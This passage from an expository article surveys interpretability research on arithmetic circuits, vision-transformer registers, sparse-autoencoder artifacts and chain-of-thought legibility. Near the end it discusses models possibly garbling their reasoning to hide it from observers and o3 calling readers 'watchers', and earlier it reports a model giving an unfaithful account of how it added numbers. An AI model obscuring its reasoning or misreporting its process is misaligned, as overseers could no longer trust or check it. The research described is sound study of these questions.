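Nanda and colleagues then changed the output and measured the loss, a penalty that is high when the network gives the right answer a low probability. Removing any one of the five key frequencies raised the loss substantially, while removing any other frequency did not raise it. When they kept the key frequencies and removed nearly everything else, the loss fell by 70%, so the discarded part was apparently noise. Removing the ten directions that carry the sines and cosines from the neurons to the output raised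 the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that guessing would give.

Tests of the key frequencies also showed that the network was switching from memorized answers to rotation well before it started to get new pairs right. For thousands of passes through the data, its performance on the training pairs and on new pairs barely changed, but removing the key frequencies hurt its performance on the training pairs more and more.

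### The same circles with a different algorithm

These tests show that the network depends on the circles, but a network can add with circles in more than one way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared two similar networks that added modulo 59. One was a standard transformer, and the other had attention that could not vary with the input. Both arranged the numbers in circles, but only the standard one used the rotation method, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock.

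The other network used a method called the Pizza, which averages the two points. Modulo 7, the midpoint between 5 and 4 and the midpoint between 6 and 3 are on the same line through the center of the circle, because both pairs add up to 9. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network can find the answer by checking which line the midpoint is closest to. The midpoint of 5 and 4 is 90% of the way from the center to the edge, but the midpoint of 6 and 3 is only 22% of the way. All the lines meet at the center, so 6 + 3 is harder to get right than 5 + 4.

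The Pizza method should therefore have a weakness that the Clock doesn't. The right answer's score should be multiplied by |cos(½(α − β))|, so it should depend on how far apart the two numbers are. When Zhong and colleagues left the second network only one of its circles, its accuracy fell to zero at certain distances. The standard network's accuracy did not depend on distance. The second network was right 91.4% of the time with three circles, compared with 32.8% with one, because the circles are weak at different distances.

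Both networks would perform badly without their circles, so removing a frequency could not have distinguished the two methods. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that such networks share one algorithm at a more abstract level. That doesn't contradict Zhong and colleagues, since two programs can implement the same abstract algorithm and still fail on different inputs.

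The choice of tool can also hide a mechanism like this. Networks that learned modular multiplication seemed to use waves of every frequency, which suggested a less interpretable method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces that impression to the Fourier transform researchers had used, which suits addition but not multiplication. Modulo 7, every number except 0 is a power of 3, so one can multiply two of these numbers by adding their exponents. For example, 6 is 3³ and 4 is 3⁴, so their product is 3⁷. The powers repeat every six steps, so 3⁷ equals 3¹, or 3, which is also the remainder when 6 × 4 = 24 is divided by 7. With the numbers arranged by exponent, only a few frequencies remain. The messy spectrum was a method artifact, and the network was adding exponents on a clock.

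### How language models add

Language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text, where sums don't wrap around. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) nevertheless found that three models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, represent numbers on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The number 17 is at position 1 on the first circle, 2 on the second, 7 on the third and 17 on the last. The models also represent a number's size along a straight line, and a circle combined with a line makes a helix.

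To check whether GPT-J used the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced its activations for a number with values calculated from the fitted helix. Patching in the real activations raised the right answer's score by 8.34, and the helix values raised it by 7.21. A polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by only 3.09. As a control, they fitted a helix to the numbers in shuffled order, and it had no comparable effect, so the formula is not flexible enough to work for any arrangement.

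"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" concludes that the models it studied add with the Clock method, which treats numbers as angles and adds the angles. In GPT-J, attention brings together the helices that represent the two numbers, a few middle layers build the helix for the sum, and later layers convert it into an answer. However, the researchers could not isolate the step in which the model would apply the trigonometric formulas for the sum of two angles.

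Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had concluded instead that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single algorithm. They found that many individual neurons followed simple rules. One neuron, for example, was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of answers in that range. Each rule has a small effect, and the right answer gets the highest score because many rules favor it. Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems it covers, which had been 95%, by an average of 29 percentage points. Accuracy on other problems fell less.

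#### Different models or different methods?

Differences between the models can't explain much of this disagreement, because both teams studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with closely related versions of Llama. But Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted waves to whole sets of activations, while Nikankin and colleagues sorted neurons into categories they had defined themselves, such as ranges and remainders. A neuron that responds to even numbers counts as a heuristic in the Nikankin study and as part of the period-2 circle in Kantamneni and Tegmark's.

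*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) identifies 28 neurons in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, about 0.2% of that layer. Switching them off cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. Each neuron responds periodically to the sum, so on its own it looks like a simple rule. But neurons with the same period write to the same circle, and their contributions add up to a vector that points at the answer. Two of the neurons track whether the sum is odd or even. When the researchers switched off just those two, the model gave more probability to neighboring answers with the wrong parity.

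Some of the conflict remains. With only the 28 neurons left active in that layer, accuracy was 86%, and most of the new errors came from sums of two large numbers. Feucht and colleagues suspect that they missed neurons with long periods, and over a limited range such a neuron could look like one of Nikankin's range rules. Nikankin and colleagues also studied subtraction, multiplication and division, and found that about 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it, which a shared addition mechanism doesn't explain. They cite the models' mistakes as a sign that the models use no robust algorithm, but an imprecise rotation would also produce mistakes.

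#### Adding months in base 10

Feucht and colleagues focused on questions such as "what month is six months after August?" Llama treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. It does this with the same neurons and base-10 circles that it uses for ordinary sums. Llama also represents the months in a circle, so one would expect it to move six steps around that circle, but the researchers couldn't find the circle at the point where the model combines the two inputs.

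Moving activations between tasks confirmed this. Activations from the August question, patched into an unrelated addition problem, made the model answer 14, or sometimes 114. Activations from "6+8=", patched into a question about months, made it answer February. Llama often gets questions like "twenty months after October" wrong, but in 63% of patches from such questions, the activations contained the correct sum, here 30. The model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that further training on month questions sharpened the base-10 circles.

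The 12-month circle is in the model, and it would have been a much more plausible explanation. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* is a plain-language account of the same work by Goodfire, where many of the researchers are based. It says that representing a number with several circles probably seems like "an alien solution", but argues that the circles can't be artifacts of visualization because changing them changes the answer. However, the researchers had to enlarge the circles to ten times their natural size to get this effect, so other parts of the model probably contribute too.

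#### A textbook answer about a different method

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The researchers built an approximate copy of the model out of more interpretable features, traced the sum through the copy, and then tested their findings on the model itself. They found two parallel paths. One estimated that the sum was near 92, and the other used the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that it ended in 5. Together, these results give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

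The last-digit feature also turned up in unexpected places, including a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The publication year, 1995, is the volume number plus 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for "6 plus 9" with the one for "9 plus 9", the model's prediction changed to 1998.

Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model how it had got 95. It described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. But when they traced the answer in that conversation, they found the same two paths as before, so the familiar explanation was unfaithful. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, while its ability to add developed separately.

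The two paths also resemble the other findings. The last-digit path has the same function as a circle with period 10, and the estimate has the same function as the line or the long circle. Each feature on its own looks like a heuristic. However, Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, so it may have missed other things the model does when it adds.

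### Bright spots in empty background

A second kind of case began with attention maps that looked broken. A vision transformer represents each patch of an image as a list of numbers called a token, and an extra class token summarizes the whole image. An attention map shows how strongly the class token draws on each patch. In DINO, a 2021 model, these maps neatly outlined the objects in a photograph, but in its stronger successor, DINOv2, they had bright spots scattered over empty background.

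*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) traced the spots to about 2% of tokens, whose norm (the overall size of their numbers) was roughly ten times the usual. These tokens appeared only in the larger versions of DINOv2, and only after a third of the training. They tended to replace patches that looked almost the same as their neighbors, such as plain sky, where overwriting the contents lost little information.

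To find out what the tokens contained, the researchers trained simple probes to make predictions from a single token:

| What the probe predicted | Accuracy from an ordinary token (%) | Accuracy from a high-norm token (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the patch | 41.7 | 22.8 |
| Type of aircraft in the image | 17.1 | 79.1 |
| Type of car in the image | 10.8 | 85.2 |
| ImageNet class of the image | 65.8 | 69.0 |

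A high-norm token from the background has lost much of the information about its own patch, but a probe can use it to identify an aircraft elsewhere in the picture. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the network reuses uninformative patches to store information about the whole image. However, high-norm tokens have only a small advantage over ordinary tokens on ImageNet, and this evidence comes only from probes.

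The researchers then ran a better test of whether the network overwrites patches because it has nowhere else to store information. If so, it should stop when given other storage space. They added a few blank tokens, called registers, and trained new models from scratch. The high-norm patches disappeared, and the registers took on the large values instead. On the aircraft images, a probe scored 71.1% on a register, close to the 73.3% for a high-norm patch in a model without registers.

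The attention maps became clean, and DINOv2's ImageNet accuracy rose from 84.3% to 84.8%. A method that locates objects using the model's internal features improved from 35.3% to 55.4% on one set of photographs. The same method got slightly worse with another model, OpenCLIP.

Darcet and colleagues did find one true artifact. In the original DINOv2, the spots were more common in certain vertical stripes because the training software had shrunk a grid of position information without smoothing it first. Adding the smoothing removed the stripes but not the spots, so the flaw had influenced where the network stored its information but hadn't caused the storage.

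#### Moving the spots

In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) cleaned up the maps without retraining. In OpenCLIP, fewer than ten neurons seemed to create the spots. The researchers could put the spots anywhere in the image, even in the shape of a heart, by changing where those neurons were active. Doing the same with random neurons had little effect.

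They then moved the large values into a blank token outside the image. The maps became clean, and the model's ImageNet accuracy stayed at 71.3%. When they switched the neurons off instead, accuracy dropped by about 20%. So the network needs these values, but their location hardly matters.

The spots can therefore reflect real computation and still be a nuisance. The attention map is correct, because the class token does draw heavily on those tokens, but it is a mistake to assume that a token still describes the patch it started from. People made a similar mistake with the latent that seemed to respond to an open mouth. Getting rid of the spots makes sense for outlining an object, but blurring them out of the picture would hide how the network works.

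The storage also harms the network by destroying information about the patches. Jiang and colleagues used this effect to defend against some attacks that fool a model by putting a misleading word in the image. Moving the spots onto the word made the model 43% more robust to these attacks.

Some vision transformers may not have such tokens. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) compares several architectures and defines outliers as the 2% of tokens with the largest norms in each model. Every model has outliers under this definition, so finding them is not evidence of storage. Such evidence would require the outliers to differ from other tokens in more than their norms, as they did in DINOv2.

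### What made these cases convincing

Damaging a network usually makes it worse, so a drop in accuracy is weak support for any one explanation. The explanations that were accepted predicted what would change and how. The Pizza method predicted which sums would fail, and swapping one last-digit feature changed a year by exactly three. Adding registers to the network removed the spots in its attention maps, which would not have happened if the spots had come from how the maps were drawn.

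Researchers also ruled out simpler explanations for the results by running the same tests with shuffled numbers or random neurons. None of this required a complete account of the mechanism. Kantamneni and Tegmark never isolated the trigonometric step, and Darcet and colleagues could not fully determine which aspects of training produced the spots.

Existing concepts also helped researchers recognize these mechanisms. Mathematicians have used Fourier series for two centuries, and computer engineers were familiar with registers. Once someone made the connection, it suggested what to test next. A mechanism with no such counterpart would be much harder to confirm, even if the network depended on it just as heavily. About 9% of the important neurons that Nikankin and colleagues examined fitted none of their categories and had no pattern they could clearly identify. Those neurons might be doing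 something nobody has thought of yet, or just following a mixture of ordinary rules.

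## What sparse dictionaries add and discard

A neuron that follows a mixture of rules is hard to name. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to separate such mixtures, but they return latents even when their assumptions don't fit the model. A latent that nobody can name may therefore come from those assumptions rather than from the model.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, set out the calculation. An encoder takes a layer's activations x, multiplies them by weights, adds constants and replaces negative results with zero:

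f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

Each number in f is the activation of one latent. A decoder then builds an approximate copy of x by adding up one direction per latent, scaled by that latent's activation:

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Training adjusts the weights and constants to make this loss as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m)

The first term is the squared error of the copy. The second, called an L1 penalty, adds λ for each unit of activation, which pushes most latents to zero. An L1 penalty also made AlphaZero's concept vectors sparse. Leask and colleagues trained SAEs on GPT-2 Small, an early language model with 768 activations at the point they studied. Their largest dictionary had 98,304 latents, but only about 44 were active on a typical token (a word or a piece of one).

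An SAE could make a decoder direction ten times longer and the matching activation ten times smaller. This would cut the penalty on that activation by 90% without changing the reconstruction. Researchers prevent this by fixing the length of every decoder direction at 1.

### Shrinking strong features and deleting weak ones

Take a single activation x, a single latent whose activation f serves as the copy, and λ = 0.2. The loss is

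(x − f)² + 0.2f, where f cannot be negative.

The slope of the loss is −2(x − f) + 0.2, which is zero at f = x − 0.1, so an activation of 1 becomes 0.9. The loss is then 0.01 + 0.18 = 0.19, slightly less than the 0.2 for a perfect copy. For an activation of 0.08, the formula gives −0.02, but f can't be negative, so it is 0. Leaving this feature out gives a loss of 0.0064, while copying it exactly would give 0.016.

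The deletion is the bigger worry for anyone looking for unfamiliar cognition. Suppose ten features that seldom occur together all appear in one text, each at a strength of 0.08. Together they could affect the model's output as much as one feature at 0.8, but the SAE would show none of them.

Newer designs avoid the shrinkage by choosing the active latents differently. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest activations for each token and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so some tokens can use more latents than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent, leaves activations above it unchanged, and sets those below it to zero. With a threshold of 0.1, an activation of 1 stays at 1, but an activation of 0.08 becomes 0.

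### Blue squares and missing algebra

The penalty also affects what the latents stand for. Leask and colleagues imagine a network that represents three colors and three shapes. A small dictionary can have six latents, one for each color and each shape, and use two of them to represent a blue square. A larger dictionary can have nine latents, one for each combination, and represent the blue square with just one, which lowers the penalty.

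If the color and the shape each have a strength of 1 and their directions are perpendicular, separate latents for them have a total activation of 2. A single latent pointing along the diagonal has an activation of only √2, about 1.41. It reconstructs the input equally well with a lower penalty on total activation, so training favors a "blue square" latent even if the network handles color and shape independently.

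Sparsity can also keep a latent from activating on some of the inputs it should cover, an effect known as absorption. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) gives the example of a mathematics latent that stays off when the text is about algebra, because a more specific algebra latent is active. If the algebra latent's direction already includes the general mathematics part, activating both would add to the sparsity penalty without improving the reconstruction. A researcher who saw the mathematics latent respond to geometry and fractions but not to algebra might conclude that the model doesn't treat algebra as mathematics, when the gap is a method artifact.

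Latents may also split as the dictionary grows. In one case, a larger dictionary replaced a latent for base64, a way of writing data as plain characters, with separate latents for letters, digits and encoded text. To test whether larger dictionaries only make finer distinctions, Leask and colleagues moved latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one and checked whether its reconstruction of the model's activations improved. Some latents duplicated what the smaller SAE already had, but others added information. Of the larger SAE's 1,536 latents, 657, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close counterpart among the smaller SAE's 768.

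The latents in larger dictionaries could be broken down further, too. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of a dictionary with 49,152 latents. This second SAE split a latent for Albert Einstein into pieces that included scientists, famous people, German, and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a latent's pieces, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time.

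This is reasonable evidence that many latents are compounds. It is weaker evidence about the model's own units, because the second SAE is based on the same assumption as the first and is trained to describe any set of directions using a few parts. Those parts also accounted for only 55% of the variation in the first SAE's directions. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing one that suits the task.

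### Circles cut into pieces

A latent has a single direction, but some concepts need more than one. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange days of the week and months in circles, and that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles to add days and months. Feucht and colleagues later found that Llama 3.1 8B adds months with its base-10 circles rather than a circle of months, so models may not generally use day and month circles for addition.

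If a model represents the days of the week as points on a circle of radius 1, a dictionary could cover the circle with four latents pointing up, down, left and right. Most days would then need two latents, with a total activation of up to 1.41. With one latent per day, each day needs an activation of only 1, so the sparsity penalty favors seven latents. The dictionary then lists Monday, Tuesday and so on as separate entries, and their names don't show that the model represents the days in a circle.

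Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, examined how five types of SAE handle such curved concepts in Llama 3.1 8B. The copy kept improving as the researchers added latents well beyond the number of dimensions the curve occupied, whereas ideally a small fixed group of latents would cover the whole curve. Each latent covered a short stretch of the curve, and many stretches overlapped. For the concept of calendar years, most SAEs had some latents that responded to the last digit, becoming active every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade.

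The curves affect the model's output. When Bhalla and colleagues gradually moved activations from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly. A latent that covers one stretch of a curve therefore reflects real structure in the model, but the SAE determines where that stretch begins and ends.

Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this could help explain why two SAEs trained on the same activations often learn different latents. Two dictionaries can divide a color wheel at different points and reconstruct it equally well. If they are right, a latent's absence from a second dictionary is only weak evidence that it was an artifact.

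It also means that a latent may make sense only as part of a group. Bhalla and colleagues couldn't recover the groups for colors, days and temperature by comparing decoder directions, but they could by looking at which latents tended to activate together or tended not to. A similar search found a curve they hadn't been looking for, which tracked the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. They consider these searches a workaround, since latents that respond to several things make the statistics less clear.

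### Concepts that a design cannot isolate

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument by linking each SAE design to the kinds of concept it can find. It starts from the fact that a ReLU latent is active everywhere on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose the activation along some direction is 0 when neither of two concepts is present, 1 for concept A and 3 for concept B. No ReLU latent along this direction can be active at 1 but off at both 0 and 3, so none can pick out concept A.

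Hindupur and colleagues tested this on artificial clusters of points, using a score that is 1 when a latent is active on all of a cluster's points and no others. ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 on a cluster that a flat boundary could separate from the rest, but at most 0.5 on a cluster that no flat boundary could separate.

TopK has a different weakness because it allows the same number of latents for every input. When the clusters occupied between 6 and 126 dimensions, a TopK SAE explained 80% of a cluster's variation only if k exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions. Hindupur and colleagues designed an alternative, SpaDE, that scored 1 on both kinds of cluster in the boundary test. But SpaDE assumes concepts are separated by distance, and it can divide them too finely.

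Much of this evidence comes from artificial data, where the researchers knew the concepts because they had created them. In a real model, a latent that appears in one dictionary design but not another could be an artifact of the first or a real concept missing from the second.

Every design also fails to reconstruct part of the activations. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) divided this error into a part that a linear function of the activations can predict and a part that it can't. New SAEs trained on the nonlinear part reconstructed it less accurately and produced less interpretable latents. The paper suggests that the nonlinear part may contain fewer features that SAEs have not yet learned. It could also contain structure that doesn't break down into a few directions. An SAE would produce poor latents in either case, so we can't use them to tell these possibilities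 apart.

### Latents that are active too often

SAEs are supposed to produce latents that are rarely active, yet some are active on 10% to 50% of tokens. These dense latents are hard to interpret from the texts that activate them, and some researchers have added penalties to remove them. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether dense latents come from the training procedure or from the model.

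Sun and colleagues trained SAEs on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They then removed the directions spanned by the dense latents from the model's activations and trained new SAEs on what was left. The new SAEs learned almost no dense latents, though they should have learned them again if the training procedure produced dense latents regardless of the data. As a control, they removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents instead, and the new SAEs still learned many dense ones. The result was the same for two dictionary sizes.

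So the dense latents depend on something in the activations. The control could have been stricter, though, because dense latents may account for much more of the activations' variation than the same number of ordinary latents, in which case removing them changed the activations more. The experiment also can't show that the model uses these directions.

The SAE did introduce a method artifact by splitting single quantities in the model into two latents. Most latents active on more than 30% of tokens came in pairs pointing in almost opposite directions. A latent's activation can't be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that varies between, say, −1 and 1. If the quantity is positive about half the time, each latent will be active on about half the tokens.

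Sun and colleagues sorted the latents they could explain into six groups:

| Group | What the latents follow | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the text, paragraph or sentence | Correlation |
| Context-binding | A topic in the current text, which changes from one text to another | Steering the model's output |
| Nullspace | For some of them, how spread out the model's predictions are | Removing the direction |
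| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | Which tokens the latent promotes |
| Meaningful-word | Whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | Correlation |
| Principal-component | The direction in which the activations vary most | Overlap between directions |

The nullspace latents look strange but have a function. They lie mostly in directions that have almost no effect on the model's final step, which turns activations into scores for each possible next token. The tokens they promote are mostly meaningless fragments. But when Sun and colleagues removed one such direction, the model's predictions became more concentrated on a few tokens.

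The explanation seems to involve a step that rescales the activations before the final step. Suppose the activations have a useful part of length 3 and, at right angles to it, an ignored part of length 4. Dividing by the total length of 5 shrinks the useful part to 0.6. Without the ignored part, the useful part would be 1, and the differences between the token scores would be larger. The model could therefore adjust its confidence by writing to a direction that has almost no direct effect on the scores. When the researchers held the scale fixed, removing the direction had much less effect, as expected if the rescaling is responsible.

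Examples collected from many texts would be a poor guide to the context-binding latents. One pair seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model along such directions and asked a language model which topic the continuation resembled. The judgment was unclear in 2% to 5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, but in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. Sun and colleagues suggest that the latents may mark whichever topic is active, but they can't rule out an abstract property that nobody has described.

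More than half of the dense latents remain unexplained. Sun and colleagues suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features, so the title's claim that dense latents are features doesn't cover all of them.

### Concepts that only looked new

A crosscoder is an SAE trained jointly on the activations of a base language model and a version fine-tuned for a purpose such as chat, to show what fine-tuning changed. Each latent has one activation f, shared by both models, but two decoder directions, d_base and d_chat. If d_base shrinks to zero, the latent contributes nothing to the reconstruction of the base model's activations. Earlier researchers took this as a sign that fine-tuning had introduced the concept the latent represents.

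Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that most of these apparently new concepts in Gemma 2 2B were already in the base model. They traced the mistake to the L1 penalty, which charges each latent in proportion to

f · (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖).

One problem, which they call complete shrinkage, appears when the earlier one-dimensional example is extended to two models. Suppose a concept has a strength of 0.2 in the chat model and 0.08 in the base model. With the same penalty as before, the crosscoder records 0.1 for the chat model and 0 for the base model, so the concept looks new even though fine-tuning only made it two and a half times stronger.

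Latent decoupling can happen even when the concept is equally strong in both models. With f and both lengths equal to 1, a shared latent adds 2 to the penalty. The crosscoder could instead use one latent for the base model and another for the chat model, each adding 1. Both options reconstruct the activations identically and have the same total penalty, so training does not favor the shared latent. Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of latents, one from each model, with nearly the same direction. About 60% of the pairs were active mainly in different contexts, which suggests that the two models sometimes store a concept in the same way but use it differently.

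#### Checking against the activations

The researchers developed a test called latent scaling. They took a supposedly new latent and found the multiple β of its chat direction that came closest to the base model's activations, by minimizing the sum over all texts of

‖β · f · d_chat − h_base‖²,

where h_base stands for those activations. They did the same for the chat model and divided the first β by the second. A ratio near 0 means that the concept is new, and a ratio near 1 means that both models have it equally. The shrunken concept in the example has a ratio of 0.08/0.2, or 0.4.

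Running the test separately on the crosscoder's reconstruction of the base model's activations and on the reconstruction error shows which problem occurred. With complete shrinkage, the concept appears in the error. With latent decoupling, other latents represent the concept, so it appears in the reconstruction.

Minder and colleagues also trained crosscoders with BatchTopK, which limits the number of active latents. A shared latent uses up one place, whereas a separate latent for each model uses two, so decoupling is no longer free. Nor does this method charge for the length of a direction, which removes the pressure to shrink it to zero. The table counts a latent as falsely new if its ratio was above 0.6:

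| Models compared | Falsely new with the L1 penalty | Falsely new with BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 2,132 of 3,176 (67.1%) | 1 of 134 (0.7%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 1,210 of 2,442 (49.5%) | 13 of 97 (13.4%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,071 of 1,844 (58.1%) | 2 of 17 (11.8%) |
| Gemma 2 2B, chat and medical | 235 of 246 (95.5%) | 0 of 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, before and after more reasoning training | 58 of 59 (98.3%) | 0 of 0 |

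In the last two comparisons, BatchTopK made no false identifications because it marked nothing as new. It also has its own bias toward shared latents. A latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, 1.2 in total, is chosen over one that reduces it by 1.0 in a single model, so a truly new concept could be left out. When Minder and colleagues removed this bias, the crosscoder marked more latents as new, but decoupling also increased.

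To check which latents affected behavior, they then added latents to the base model's activations, ran the result through the rest of the chat model, and measured how far the predictions were from the chat model's own. With BatchTopK, the half of the latents that looked newest closed 50% of the gap over the first few tokens of a response, compared with 6% for the other half. With the L1 penalty, the half that looked newest did no better than the other half. But when they added all the latents, the two crosscoders closed almost the same share of the gap, so the L1 version had captured the information but mislabeled it.

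Measured over full responses, 41% of the gap remained even with every latent included. The part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoders did not reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than the part they did. Looking only at the latents would therefore miss much of what fine-tuning changed.

#### Removing the source or changing the tool

Sun and colleagues changed only the activations, while Minder and colleagues changed only the tool. The removal test would probably have missed the crosscoder problem. If someone deleted the directions of the concepts wrongly labeled new from both models and retrained the crosscoder, the latents for those concepts would disappear, because the concepts themselves are real.

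Changing the tool doesn't by itself settle whether a finding is an artifact, either. For example, a penalty can remove dense latents even if they are meaningful. Minder and colleagues have a stronger case because latent scaling uses the original activations, so it doesn't depend on which crosscoder is right.

How easy a latent was to interpret did not reliably indicate whether it was an artifact. In the L1 crosscoder, the latents most affected by shrinkage and decoupling were also harder to interpret. Discarding hard-to-interpret latents would have removed many artifacts there, but the same rule would have discarded Gemma's confidence control.

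### Latents that a paraphrase switches off

A latent with a clear meaning can still be unreliable. Tian and colleagues gave a language model texts that activated a latent, had it write similar ones, and checked whether those activated the latent too. Of 1,347 highly interpretable latents from an SAE with about a million, only 82 (about 6%) activated on no more than half of the new texts. People judged 79% of the texts that failed to activate the latent indistinguishable from the originals, close to the 83% for texts that did activate it. Examples of what activates a latent therefore can't reveal whether it has this problem.

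*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traced one cause in TopK SAEs. Suppose k is 2 and three latents score 0.90, 0.50 and 0.49. If a paraphrase changes the last two scores to 0.49 and 0.50, the second latent switches off and the third switches on, although the evidence for each has hardly changed.

Huang and colleagues trained SAEs on GPT-2 with three dictionary sizes and three values of k. For latents active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, the chance of staying active after the input was paraphrased fell from 64.5% at k = 32 to 49.7% at k = 128. Dictionary size made little difference. Reconstructions became more accurate as k rose, so a researcher who chose an SAE by reconstruction error would have picked one whose latents were the least stable under paraphrase.

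Tian and colleagues had found that larger dictionaries were less reliable on average. Both results may be right, since Tian's team studied much larger dictionaries and included SAEs that use thresholds instead of a fixed k. Huang's SAEs were trained on at most 10 million tokens, compared with 300 million for Leask's, so the exact percentages may not hold for fully trained SAEs.

A latent's distance from the cutoff partly predicts whether it will stay active after a paraphrase. In one SAE, 94.1% of the activations closest to the cutoff disappeared after a paraphrase, compared with 0.6% of those farthest away. Huang and colleagues trained SAEs to keep a text's active latents ranked above their closest competitors when the wording changed. This raised the reliability of rare latents by 8.8 percentage points on new texts, with little effect on reconstruction accuracy. The training could also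 suppress real signals, because some rare latents may track the wording itself and should switch off when it changes.

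## Reasoning text that people cannot follow

Before answering a hard question, many language models write a long passage called a chain of thought. Researchers can read it without training a second network, which they have to do to get latents out of a model. The passage looks like an explanation and usually reads like a person's rough notes, but sometimes it turns into nonsense partway through and the model's answer is still right. The text may therefore not be a reliable record of how the model reached its answer.

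A language model writes one token at a time, running a new pass through the network over all the text so far to produce each one. *State over Tokens* (2025) so describes the reasoning text as the place where a computation keeps its state between passes. A token can hold state whatever it means in English, much as a knot in a handkerchief can remind someone to buy milk.

Training does little to keep the text readable either. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure, a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes its reasoning and an answer, a program checks the answer, and training makes the whole text more likely if the answer was right. This procedure typically does not directly reward or penalize the reasoning.

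### What the odd passages look like

Many of the best-known examples come from o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) reprints a passage that includes "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade" and then repeats a few of these words more than ten times. In a milder case, o3 used "watchers" for people who might be reading its reasoning. A commenter on the same essay describes blocks of dots, nearly all exactly 16 dots long, in the reasoning of GPT-5, a later OpenAI model.

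Reasoning that mixes languages is less mysterious. A comment on *The Unintelligibility is Ours*, another online essay, quotes OpenAI's report that 0.55% of GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. The testers found that the foreign words often made sense in their English sentences. A bilingual reader could follow these passages, so this is at most a misread mechanism. But the foreign words were also more common where the reasoning was stuck in a loop.

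### What each explanation predicts

1a3orn lists six possible causes, which can overlap, and suggests how removing the odd words would affect accuracy under several of them. The same approach extends to other tests:

| Explanation | Delete the passage | Shuffle it | Put it in plain English | Give it to another model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed thought, like shorthand | Accuracy falls | Falls if the order matters | Little change | Helps |
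| Private vocabulary | Accuracy falls | Falls if the order matters | Falls, because the translation loses the meaning | Helps only closely related models |
| Filler that gives the model more steps or a fresh start | Falls somewhat | Little change | Little change if the length stays the same | May help |
| Residue of training | Little change | Little change | Little change | No help |
| Sampling trouble, a fault in how someone runs the model | No loss, perhaps a gain | Little change | Little change | No help |

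Models might also garble their reasoning to hide it from people. 1a3orn doubts this, because o3 used "marinade" more often when solving routine science puzzles (8,344 times the rate in ordinary text) than in tests of its alignment (6,943 times), where it would have had more reason to hide something.

Residue can build up because the training method doesn't distinguish words that helped from words that didn't. In GRPO, a common version, the model makes several attempts at a problem, and each attempt gets a reward of 1 or 0. Training subtracts the average reward from each attempt's reward, divides by the standard deviation, and applies the result as a push to every token in that attempt. If two attempts out of eight succeed, their tokens get +1.73 and the tokens in the other six get −0.58. If a useless word appears once in every attempt, its pushes cancel out. If it appears once in each success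 and in only one failure, its net push is about 2.9. Over many problems such accidents should mostly average out, but they won't if the word tends to follow good reasoning.

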